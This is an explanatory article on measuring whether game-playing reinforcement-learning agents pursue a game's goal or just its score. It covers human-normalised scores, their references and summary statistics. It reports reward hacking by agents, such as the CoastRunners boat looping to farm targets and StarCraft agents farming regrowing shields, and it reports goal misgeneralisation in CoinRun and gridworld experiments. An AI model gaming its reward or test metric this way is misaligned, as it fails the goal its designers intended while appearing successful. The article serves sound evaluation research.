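# Measuring whether a game-playing agent pursues the game's goal or its score

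## Score, goal and what the agent has learned to aim at

Researchers who train software to play video games usually judge the result by points. Points are easy to record because the game already counts them, and they make it easy to compare two programs on the same game. But most games have a goal other than points, such as finishing a race or bringing an amulet out of a dungeon, and a program can collect points without achieving that goal. Anyone who wants to know whether the program plays the game as intended also has to find out how far it got toward the game's goal and what it is aiming at.

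The best-known case is a boat race called CoastRunners, which the AI company OpenAI used in 2016 to try out Universe, its software for measuring and training game-playing programs. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives no points for getting round the course, only for hitting targets laid out along it. OpenAI assumed that the points would still reflect how well a player raced, and put the game into an internal benchmark. The trained program found an isolated lagoon where it could move in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The program still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than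 was possible by completing the course normally.

The usual measure, a human-normalised score, would have rated the CoastRunners boat as better than human even though it never finished the race. This score rescales points so that random play is 0 and a chosen human reference is 1. OpenAI gave no figure for random play in CoastRunners, but as long as people outscore random play, a program that outscores people gets more than 1. The boat would get 1.2 if random play earned nothing, and slightly more if random play earned a few points.

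### How an agent learns from points

The failure in CoastRunners came from reinforcement learning working normally. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the set-up as a series of timesteps. At each timestep, the agent (the program in training) takes an action, such as a joystick movement. Its environment then returns an observation, such as a game screen, and a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has seen and done so far. An episode is one play of the game from start to finish.

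Training adjusts the policy so that the rewards in an episode add up to as much as possible on average. That sum is the return. Most methods shrink later rewards a little, so that the agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point today.

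*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the platform used in much of the research on game-playing agents. The platform is built around an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and gives researchers several dozen games through one interface. The agent sees the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. An episode begins after a reset and ends when the game does or after a preset number of frames. The reward varies by game but is typically the change in score since the last frame.

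If each reward is a change in the score, the undiscounted rewards of an episode add up to the final score. Researchers therefore train the agent to increase the same score they later report, so any flaw in the score affects both training and evaluation.

Imperfect but easily measured proxies often work well, as OpenAI acknowledged, and Leike and colleagues state the common view that an Atari game's score captures how well the agent is playing. The first results from the Arcade Learning Environment included exceptions. In Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, Bellemare and colleagues got their best scores from a policy that did nothing, because an agent that doesn't play loses no points. They also needed a frame limit, partly because an agent could keep a game of Tennis going forever by never serving.

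The training reward may also differ from the game score. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses Atari agents whose rewards came from a learned model, which tended to give reward when the agent could expect points but had not yet scored them. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key, it stayed on the top rung indefinitely, collecting learned reward but no points. In such cases the game score can reveal the problem, because the agent did not train on it.

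### Points, progress and aim

An evaluator needs more than one number to answer three questions: how many points the agent earned, how far it got toward the intended goal (what the game's makers or the evaluator want done), and what the agent is aiming at. The first two answers are clear enough for CoastRunners, where the agent earned more points than people do but didn't finish the race. To answer the second question in general, an evaluator needs a goal-progress measure, which is a number computed from the states of the game regardless of the points earned. For example, *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) counts rescued divers alongside the score in the submarine game Seaquest.

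What the agent aims at is harder to determine, even if "aim" only describes its behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well. They do not require the agent to represent the goal internally or want it, and they note that several goals may fit the same behaviour. For example, the boat's circling in the lagoon fits the goal of earning as many points as possible, but it also fits a much narrower habit of going round that one spot and hitting whatever appears there. OpenAI's post contains nothing that would distinguish the two, but a test with the targets moved might.

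Unusual play is weak evidence that an agent has learned the wrong aim. Leike and colleagues contrast degenerate solutions, for which they cite OpenAI's post, with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, but it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. Both differ from what people do, but only Move 37 served the intention of whoever set the task. An evaluator therefore has to state the goal before measuring anything, and can't define it as playing like a person.

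### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can miss the intended goal because it is rewarded for the wrong thing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's actual preferences, and defines reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting the mismatch. CoastRunners is the standard example of reward hacking.

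Google DeepMind (2020) explains the mechanism as reward shaping, which means rewarding the agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that each reward equals the change in some quantity attached to the state of the game, such as distance covered along the course. With rewards of this kind, a boat that circles back to its starting point loses on the way back what it gained on the way out (ignoring discounting). In CoastRunners, however, the targets reappear, and the boat earns the full reward each time it hits one.

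Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, add that reading the reward alone cannot reveal this kind of fault. They think the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. (They class CoastRunners as an Atari game, though OpenAI's post places it in Universe.) They also use the dungeon game NetHack to explain why designers keep using such rewards. Winning NetHack is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have almost nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly train on the score.

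Their collection includes a case in which the designers wrote the reward themselves. In a set of battles based on StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. One kind of enemy regrows its shields, so the agents learned to avoid killing these units, let the shields recover and then damage them again. The number of battles won would reveal this problem, which would not be visible from the reward alone.

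An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) argues that training on an objective does not guarantee that the agent pursues it, because the agent may have learned a stand-in that coincided with the objective during training. In the platform game CoinRun, for example, their agent learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) follows the standard textbook in describing the reward signal as what defines the agent's goal. That is a reasonable description of what training selects for, but the agent may end up pursuing something else.

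Langosco and colleagues use "intended objective" for what the agent is rewarded for in training, and "behavioural objective" for what it appears to optimise. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent in a changed environment keeps its skills but appears to optimise something other than the intended objective, and so earns little reward. They expect agents to learn a stand-in objective when it is simpler than the intended one or yields reward more often.

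Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from incompetence. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert bot visited them correctly alongside it, and the agent received reward only for correct visits. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot, steering skilfully round obstacles and collecting repeated penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure shows goal misgeneralisation, because the agent was still following the bot skilfully.

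A related term is "shortcut", which means a cue or habit that works in the training game without being what the task requires. A shortcut can lead an agent to pursue a wrong goal or simply to fail. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a Pong agent that beats its opponent easily but cannot return the ball once the opponent is hidden, and compares this to CoinRun. The comparison seems loose, at least by Shah and colleagues' test, because an agent that misses the ball is not obviously succeeding at anything else.

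### Where a goal measure has to be taken

An evaluator who records both points and goal progress in the game the agent trained on should be able to detect reward hacking, provided the progress measure captures the goal. The agent is exploiting a mismatch between score and goal in that game, so it earns many points while making poor progress, as with the boat.

Goal misgeneralisation usually leaves no gap between points and progress. If the stand-in and the real goal always coincide in training, an agent gets the same results by pursuing either one. Points and progress will both look good, even on a carefully designed measure.

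Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a small game called Monster Gridworld. An agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is a good strategy. They then ran it for 200 steps. After about 25 steps it had often destroyed every monster and should have switched to apples, but it kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Counting apples over 200 steps reveals this difference, but counting them over 25 steps probably would not have, because an agent that always prefers shields does well there too. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had encountered situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly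 like the one trained on 200.

Sometimes the reward alone is enough to show that something has gone wrong. In another of their experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left, and it learned continuously in a world that never reset. As its skill grew, it usually cut down every tree, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. Here the agent's own play changed the situation during training, but when the training game stays the same, the evaluator has to change it.

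### What to count and how to scale it

An evaluation can count points or goal progress, and it can report either one as a raw figure or relative to human players. A single paper can mix these methods. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a visual harness for AI systems that act in interactive worlds, divides points by the median human score on one set of games and reports raw success and progress rates on another set of tasks. For a third set, it uses the scoring rule of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of games whose rules and goals the player must discover. That rule gives credit only for completed levels, and gives more credit when the agent uses fewer actions relative to people.

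The table places these measures, with what each combination would give for the boat in the lagoon.

| What is counted | Raw | Scaled against humans |
|---|---|---|
| Points | Average game score, as in Bellemare and colleagues. The boat: a high total from targets. | Human-normalised score, or percentage of the human median as in *VISTA*. The boat: better than human. |
| Goal progress | Divers rescued, as in Emunds and colleagues, or success rate, as in *VISTA*. The boat: no races finished. | Levels completed, weighted by human action counts, as in *ARC-AGI-3*. The boat: 0 percent of the human finishing rate. |

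Human normalisation cannot fix a poor choice of what to measure. Within one game, it subtracts one constant from each agent's points and divides by another, so the agents' ranking stays the same. If circling the lagoon earns more points than finishing the race, it still scores higher after normalisation. Raw goal progress tracks the right thing but is hard to interpret, because a reader cannot tell whether three rescued divers is a lot without knowing how many a person rescues.

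## Computing a human-normalised score

To compute a human-normalised score (HNS), an evaluator first fixes the conditions of play. For each game, they average the agent's scores, subtract the random-play score, and divide by the difference between the human and random-play scores. They then combine the results across games. The conditions of play are harder to get right than the arithmetic, and some choices of conditions change the result more than tenfold.

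### The formula and its origin

If $A$ is the agent's average score in a game, $R$ the average score of random play and $H$ the human reference, then

$$\mathrm{HNS} = \frac{A - R}{|H - R|}.$$

An agent with an HNS of 0 earns as many points as random play, and an agent with an HNS of 1 earns as many as the human reference. A negative value means that the agent did worse than random play. A value of 2 means that the agent's lead over random play is twice the human's, not that it earned twice the human's points. In Pong, no agent can get an HNS above 1.18, because final scores run from −21 to 21, random play averages −20.7 and the usual human reference is 14.6.

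Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, writes the denominator as $H - R$, without the absolute value. The two versions give different results when the human scores below random play. This happened in Boxing when Bellemare and colleagues had a beginner play a few Atari games. The beginner averaged −2 points, random play averaged −1, and one of their learning agents averaged 16. The agent's HNS is 17 with the absolute value and −17 without it, which wrongly suggests that it played terribly. Neither figure is much use, because a human–random gap of one point inflates every score. With the absolute value, the human reference also gets −1 instead of 1, so a game like this needs a different reference.

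The general form of the formula comes from the same paper, in which Bellemare and colleagues gave each game a score range from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$ and rescaled a score $s$ to $(s - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$. They tried several ranges. One method divided scores by the absolute value of random play's score. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, random play scores close to 0, so agents with 10 to 20 points got normalised scores in the thousands. Another range ran from the worst to the best score of 37 simple policies, such as always pressing the same button. They called human scores a natural addition but had misgivings, because people often play without trying to maximise their score and bring knowledge that a general-purpose agent lacks.

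Fan credits the human-normalised score (HNS) to Bellemare and colleagues, although they only suggested the idea. Most researchers use the human baseline from Mnih and colleagues' 2015 paper on Deep Q-Networks (DQN), an agent that learns from screen images with a neural network. Fan says DQN was the first algorithm to reach human-level control in many Atari games as measured by HNS, and that HNS then became one of the field's most widely used measures.

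### Fixing the conditions of play

The Arcade Learning Environment was originally deterministic. Every game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of actions, without responding to the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with an algorithm called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried in a tree and replays the best one found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one.

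Their remedy, sticky actions, gives the emulator a 25 percent chance at every time step of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In the game Asterix, this cut the Brute's average from 6,909 points to 308, while DQN's only fell from 3,501 to 3,123. With the usual references for Asterix (210 for random play and 8,503.3 for the human), the Brute's HNS drops from 0.81, twice DQN's, to 0.01, while DQN's drops from 0.40 to 0.35.

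Later work adopted the setting. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses sticky actions with the same 25 percent probability in all its experiments. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, turns them on by default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores but left the newer agent Rainbow ahead of DQN.

Some researchers had instead varied the start of each game, for example by having the agent do nothing for a random number of frames. Machado and colleagues point out that this has no effect in Freeway and that methods that rely on memorisation still do well after such a start. Varying the start also leaves room for exploits that depend on a perfectly timed sequence of actions, such as one that uses a bug in Q\*bert. Sticky actions should make such exploits unreliable. They probably would not stop an agent from circling the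 lagoon in CoastRunners, because the agent can keep looping despite an occasional repeated action.

Time limits most affect the scores of agents that have learned not to die. Bellemare and colleagues ended each episode after 5 minutes, or 18,000 frames, as did Machado and colleagues. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, describe 30 minutes as the practice for Atari results, and note that *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* recommends 100 hours. An agent that collects points at a steady rate from reappearing targets would earn about six times as much in 30 minutes as in 5. If random play earns little and the human reference stays the same, the agent's HNS also grows about sixfold. An agent that finishes the game within 5 minutes gains nothing from the longer limit, so a longer limit can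 favour collecting the same targets repeatedly over finishing the game.

In games with several lives, an evaluator has to decide when an episode ends. Mnih and colleagues ended training episodes whenever DQN lost a life, which may teach an agent to avoid dying, but they still evaluated it over whole games. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because earlier work had found that ending them at each lost life can hurt performance. Whichever rule was used in training, the evaluator must compute the HNS from the points scored over the whole game. An evaluator who logs each life as a separate episode will be comparing a much lower average for the agent with human and random scores from complete games.

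DQN's training clipped each reward to its sign, so a target worth 10 points counted as much as one worth 1,000. The $A$ in the formula has to come from the game's own points, without clipping or discounting.

Finally, the evaluator has to choose which version of the agent to test. Training produces a series of checkpoints (saved copies of the agent), and the last is not always the best. Machado and colleagues trained an agent with hand-designed features on Centipede, and its average score fell from about 15,600 points after 100 million frames to about 1,190 after 200 million. Choosing the best checkpoint would give a score 13 times as high as the final one and hide the collapse. Machado and colleagues prefer to average scores over the last 100 training episodes, because that penalises unstable learning.

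Picking the best checkpoint also overstates performance because, among several equally good checkpoints, one will look best by luck. Agarwal and colleagues found that this had distorted a published comparison between an algorithm called CURL and an older one, DER. CURL's reported score was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, its result was far above CURL's published one. Their own experiments strongly suggested that DER was the better algorithm.

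Researchers usually take $H$ and $R$ from a table that dates back to 2015 rather than measuring them again under their own conditions. The table predates sticky actions, so the agent may face a handicap that the human player did not. Evaluators should rerun random play under the new conditions, which takes almost no effort, but retesting human players is much more work.

### Averaging over episodes and training runs

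An agent's score varies from one episode to the next, and it also varies between training runs, because the same algorithm trained again from scratch produces a different agent. To estimate how well the algorithm does, an evaluator averages over both. With $N$ training runs and $E$ evaluation episodes for each,

$$A = \frac{1}{NE}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{e=1}^{E} s_{n,e},$$

where $s_{n,e}$ is the final score of episode $e$ played by the agent from run $n$.

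More episodes cannot make up for having too few training runs. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from a single training run over 20 episodes per game. Three of the agents scored exactly 100 points in every episode of the detective game Private Eye. Their standard deviation of zero shows how consistently those agents play, but not how agents from a second training run would score. When the agent and the game are both deterministic, the 20 episodes may be identical. To avoid this, Lu and colleagues started one agent's games with a random number of idle frames.

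Agarwal and colleagues report that 3 to 10 training runs are common because more would take too long. Five runs on more than 50 Atari games already take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. In their experiments with DER, scores in most games were skewed, had a few extreme values or fell into separate clusters, so an average of five runs could easily be far from the average over many runs.

### A worked example with four games

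The table below applies the formula to an invented agent. The random and human scores come from Lu and colleagues, who took them from Mnih and colleagues.

| Game | Random | Human | Agent (invented) | Agent minus random | Human minus random | HNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400 | 398.3 | 28.8 | 13.83 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21 | 41.7 | 35.3 | 1.18 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 34 | 34 | 29.6 | 1.15 |
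| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 100 | 75.1 | 69,546.4 | 0.001 |

The agent beats the human reference in three games but makes almost no progress in Private Eye. Its score there, 100 points, is realistic because three of Lu and colleagues' agents scored the same. Lu and colleagues explain that agents stuck at this level collect a small reward in the opening scene and get no further, although the game spans many scenes.

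The raw scores would have been misleading, because the agent's 21 points in Pong are a perfect result while its 100 in Private Eye are close to nothing. Normalising corrects this. It also gives the agent 13.83 in Breakout, a score that is so large partly because the human reference is only 28.8 points above random play.

### Combining the games

The mean of the four scores is 4.04 and the median is 1.16. Breakout accounts for most of the mean. The other three games average 0.78, which is below the human reference, so the mean does not show that the agent is four times as good as a person at Atari games. The median is less sensitive to Breakout, but it would stay at 1.16 even if the agent had scored nothing in Private Eye.

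Agarwal and colleagues recommend other summaries. The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the scores from all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, counting any score above 1 as no shortfall. Fan describes a related measure, the capped human-normalised score, which sets every score above 1 to 1 and every score below 0 to 0 before averaging.

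The next table gives these summaries for the invented agent and two changed versions of it. One version doubles its Breakout score to 800. The other scores 60,000 in Private Eye, which is an HNS of 0.86.

| Summary | Original agent | Breakout doubled | Private Eye at 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.04 | 7.51 | 4.26 |
| Median | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| IQM | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Mean of capped scores | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
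| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Doubling an already superhuman Breakout score raises the mean by 3.47, while learning to play Private Eye almost as well as a person, which is surely the greater achievement, raises it by only 0.22. Real benchmarks have the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues examined results on 55 Atari games, and two algorithms, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, had normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9 to the mean over 55 games, so an agent that scored 0 on all the others would still look nearly human-level.

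Fan objects to the median for a different reason. Researchers can raise it by tuning an algorithm on the games near the middle, which encourages mediocre methods. He recommends reporting the mean and the median together. That is better than reporting one, but the invented agent would still be above human level on both, which would hide its inability to play Private Eye.

With four games and one run each, the IQM equals the median, because both average the middle two scores. With more games, they can differ. Suppose an agent scores 1.2 on five games and 0 on three. The median is 1.2. The IQM drops two of the zeros and two of the 1.2s and averages the rest, which gives 0.9, so only one of the three zeros lowers the IQM. On a benchmark of 26 games, an agent's six worst scores can all get worse without changing the IQM.

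Dropping the top quarter of scores can hide reward hacking. An agent that has found an endless source of points in one game may get an enormous HNS there. Excluding that score keeps it from dominating the summary, but also removes the figure that might have led someone to watch the agent play.

Capped scores and the optimality gap respond to failures, and in the table only they change much when the agent learns Private Eye. But they ignore any performance above the human reference. In Fan's example, Agent57 beats MuZero, another DeepMind agent, on capped scores but has a lower ordinary mean and median. Agarwal and colleagues say that using the optimality gap means assuming that improvement beyond a score of 1 is not very important. That assumption is suitable for testing whether an agent reaches human level in every game, but these metrics can't distinguish between two agents that both do.

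These summaries can also rank the same algorithms differently. In Agarwal and colleagues' comparison on 55 games, recent algorithms did better on the median and the IQM, but judged by the optimality gap, they appeared to have become worse at the games where agents still trail people. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend also plotting the whole distribution, showing the share of runs above each possible score. Bellemare and colleagues had proposed a similar plot that used each game's average. For the invented agent, every game is above 0, three quarters are above 1 and one quarter is above 2. The plot contains far more information than any average, but it does not identify the game in which the agent failed, which a table of scores for each game does.

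### Confidence intervals

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting an interval with every summary, computed using the stratified bootstrap. Suppose an evaluator has ten runs for each game. For each game separately, the evaluator draws ten runs at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then computes the IQM of the redrawn scores and repeats this many times (Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions). The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

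*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* tested how the number of training runs affects comparisons between algorithms. It used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits an agent's training to two to three hours of play. The study trained each of several algorithms 100 times and then checked what researchers would have concluded from fewer runs. Comparisons of medians needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, far more than most projects can do. With five runs, the estimated lead of an algorithm called SPR over another called DrQ lay anywhere between −0.09 and 0.18, so five runs were too few to tell which was better. The interquartile mean (IQM) gave much narrower intervals and was less biased. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between 3 runs and 100, while the expected IQM differed by only 0.006.

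The intervals are too narrow with only three runs, and they cover only the uncertainty from retraining on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs, to estimate how an algorithm would do on a different set of games, the intervals became much wider. The intervals also don't show whether the points measure the right thing. If every training run of the CoastRunners boat found the same lagoon, the interval around its score would still be narrow.

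### What rescaling leaves unchanged

The formula is a linear rescaling, so it never changes which agent ranks higher within one game, and points gained by reward hacking count in full. Capping the score can turn a lead into a tie but never reverses it. Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can maximise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the game's main goal. They used the score anyway because it was the most common measure.

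An agent can get an HNS above 0 without playing. In Tennis, the do-nothing policy that Bellemare and colleagues tested gets a positive HNS because random play usually loses points.

Across several games, normalising can change which agent comes out ahead, because it determines how much each game counts. For two agents tested on $M$ games, the difference between their mean scores is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M}\frac{A_{g,1} - A_{g,2}}{|H_g - R_g|},$$

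where $A_{g,1}$ and $A_{g,2}$ are their average points in game $g$. Each game's weight is one divided by the distance between the human reference and random play. With the references above, one point in Breakout counts as much as about 2,400 points in Private Eye.

Suppose one agent leads by 10 points in Breakout and the other by 10,000 in Private Eye. After normalisation, the Breakout lead is 0.35 and the Private Eye lead is 0.14, so the agent that is better at Breakout has the higher mean. If the human reference score in Breakout were 300 points instead of 30.5, the Breakout lead would be only 0.03, and the other agent would have the higher mean without either agent playing differently.

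### How current work uses it

Researchers still use human normalisation in 2026, sometimes in altered forms. On one set of games, *VISTA* simply divides points by a human score. This would not work in Pong, where an agent that averages −5.5 points would get a negative result, even though it plays far better than random and has an HNS of 0.43.

Lu and colleagues use the human–random range to compare two agents. They reproduced five agents, published between 2023 and 2025, that learn a world model, a simulator that predicts the next screen from earlier screens and the agent's actions. They froze each agent's world model, trained a new agent entirely inside it, and tested the new agent in the real game. If the model simulated the game accurately, the new agent should have played about as well as the original. To compare results across games, they divided the difference between the two agents'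 scores by $H - R$ and multiplied by 100. In Pong, an agent called Simulus averaged 20.8 points and the new agent trained in its world model averaged −11.6, a gap of about 92 percent of the human lead over random play.

They extended the test to 26 games for four of the five agents, and the replacements did worse in at least 22 games each. The normalised gap puts differences from many games on one colour scale, but it can mislead when both agents fail. In Private Eye, the original Simulus agent and its replacement both scored 100 points, so the gap is zero, as it would be if both had played perfectly.

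## Choosing the human reference

The same agent can be above or below human level depending on which human score the evaluator uses. On Atari, "human level" has meant the average score of one professional games tester, the score from an expert's best run, or the highest score anyone has registered. In Video Pinball, the highest registered score is about 50,000 times the tester's average.

### The professional tester

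The standard human reference comes from Mnih and colleagues' 2015 paper on DQN. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of up to five minutes each. The human score is the average score over those episodes. The tester used the same emulator as the agents, at its normal 60 frames a second, and like them had no sound. The tester could not pause, save or reload.

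The tester and the agent therefore saw the same thing, but they had very different amounts of practice. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, which by Fan's conversion is 38.5 days of continuous play, but the tester already knew what a ladder or a key is for. An HNS of 1 means the agent scored as many points as this person did after two hours of practice, which is a modest standard for a program that had more than a month.

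Mnih and colleagues set the threshold for human-level play lower still, at 75 percent of the tester's lead over random play. DQN reached that threshold in 29 of 49 games and equalled or beat the tester in 23.

Relying on one tester also leaves out the differences between people. The 20 episodes show how much this player's scores varied, but not how another professional would have done. Researchers' bootstrap intervals for an agent's HNS don't account for differences between players, because they treat the human score as exact.

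The human tester did badly in some games. In a widely used table, the human loses at Tennis by an average of 8.3 points, while random play loses by 23.8. The do-nothing policy scores 0, which gives it an HNS of 1.54, well above human level. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists two agents with an average of 0.0 in Tennis and puts both at 153 percent of human performance. They may have played real matches that came out level, but they would also have scored 0 if they had not played at all.

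### Two tables under one name

Two sets of scores circulate for Mnih and colleagues' human tester. One lists 6,875.4 points in Alien and 20,181.8 in Seaquest, while the other lists 7,127.7 and 42,054.7.

The first set, the original, appears in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), which introduced Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, and states that its human and random scores are those of Mnih and colleagues. The second set appears in the dueling-network paper, in a column headed "Human", with no note of who played or for how long. It does not look like a completely new measurement, because the random scores are identical in both sets, and so are the human scores for 16 of the 49 games they share, apart from one difference of 0.1.

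Longer episodes might explain part of the change. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that the dueling-network researchers let their agents play for 30 minutes instead of 5, and a human who also had 30 minutes would score more in Seaquest. But the human score in Ms. Pac-Man fell from 15,693.4 to 6,951.6, which extra time cannot explain.

The next table shows how the switch affects one agent from the dueling-network paper, a Double DQN with prioritised replay, which learns from some past experiences more often than others. The agent's scores and the random scores stay fixed while the human score changes.

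| Game | Agent | Human, original set | HNS | Human, later set | HNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 4,203.8 | 6,875.4 | 0.60 | 7,127.7 | 0.58 |
| Seaquest | 26,357.8 | 20,181.8 | 1.31 | 42,054.7 | 0.63 |
| Chopper Command | 8,600.0 | 9,881.8 | 0.86 | 7,387.8 | 1.18 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,518.7 | 15,693.4 | 0.40 | 6,951.6 | 0.93 |
| Enduro | 2,093.0 | 309.6 | 6.76 | 860.5 | 2.43 |
| Boxing | 95.6 | 4.3 | 22.74 | 12.1 | 7.96 |

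The choice of human scores hardly matters in Alien, the game where the two sets are easiest to tell apart. In Seaquest, however, the agent is superhuman by the original scores and well short of human level by the later ones. Across all 49 shared games, the choice changes whether the agent beats the human in three. The agent beats the human in Seaquest and River Raid only with the original scores, and in Chopper Command only with the later ones. These differences barely affect the median, which is 1.44 with the original set and 1.40 with the later one.

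Researchers still confuse the two sets. In 2026, Lu and colleagues printed the later set and credited it to Mnih and colleagues. They mention that DeepMind distributes the same values with its DQN Zoo software, which may be why the later set is mistaken for the original. The usual Pong reference of 14.6 also comes from the later set, while the original figure is 9.3. A perfect score of 21 in Pong therefore becomes 1.39 on the original scale and 1.18 on the later one.

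Other evaluators combine the sets. *Atari Learning Environment (via OpenAI gym)*, an unsigned results sheet, uses human scores from Mnih and colleagues where available and from Badia and colleagues (2020) for the remaining games. Those remaining scores match the later set, so the sheet's mean HNS of 979 percent is based on two human references.

A third set of human references is meant only for agents tested from "human starts". In this test, the Double DQN and dueling-network researchers also started agents from 100 positions taken from a human expert's game, to stop them from relying on memorised openings. They counted only the points earned after the starting position, with a limit of 30 minutes. The human references for this test are 6,371.3 in Alien and 40,425.8 in Seaquest.

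Two papers can publish different results from the same scores and the same references. In Video Pinball with human starts, a tuned Double DQN agent averaged 367,823.7 points. The Double DQN paper converts this into 7,221 percent of human performance, and the dueling-network paper converts it into 2,352 percent. The lower figure is the agent's score divided by the human score, with no adjustment for random play. Neither percentage is informative, because the human score (15,641.1) is lower than the random score (20,452), as *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) points out.

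### The challenge from world records

A professional with two hours of practice is much weaker than the best human player. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) compared several agents with an average human and with an expert's best run on 42 Atari games. DQfD, an agent that learns partly from human demonstrations, matched or beat the average human in 25 games but the expert's best run in only 13. For Rainbow, the count fell from 32 games to 24. A third agent, Ape-X DQN, stayed at 31, so a harder reference does not lower every agent's count.

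In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019), Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde found registered world records for 58 of the 61 games they considered and converted them to human-normalized scores (HNS). The records had a median HNS of 44 and a mean of 993. Rainbow, the leading agent they compared against, had a median of about 2 and a mean of about 8. Researchers had been calling agents superhuman for beating a reference score far below those of the best human players.

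Their benchmark, SABER, puts the record where the tester's score used to be. If $W$ is the world record, an agent's score becomes

$$\frac{A - R}{W - R}.$$

The testing rules follow Machado and colleagues in using sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions, and in giving the agent no signal when it loses a life. Fan adds that SABER counts any result above 2 as 2, which keeps a single game from dominating the average.

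The largest change to the rules is that SABER has no limit on the length of an episode, apart from a practical ceiling of 100 hours. Instead, it stops a game when the agent has earned no reward for five minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues had two reasons for dropping the 30-minute limit. Some games take much longer than that to play well, so a record holder and an agent stopped at 30 minutes are not attempting the same task. The limit also makes it hard to tell good agents apart. In Atlantis, Video Pinball and Enduro, the published scores of Ape-X, Rainbow and another agent called IQN were almost the same, because all three were still playing when time ran out.

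Removing the limit is a problem for anyone worried about reward hacking. The five-minute rule catches an agent that is stuck and earning nothing, but it would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat, which kept hitting targets and could have gone on doing so for 100 hours.

On SABER, Rainbow's median was about 3 percent, so in half of the games it covered no more than about 3 percent of the distance from random play to the record. Yet in its median game measured against the tester, the same agent had twice the tester's lead over random play. Toromanoff and colleagues also watched agents that had been called better than human. Some never left the first level, and others were stuck in a loop that gave small rewards. In River Raid, a plane has to collect fuel to stay in the air, but shooting the fuel also earns points. The agent shot the fuel and ran out, ending a flight that could have earned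 far more points.

### Agent57 and the record count

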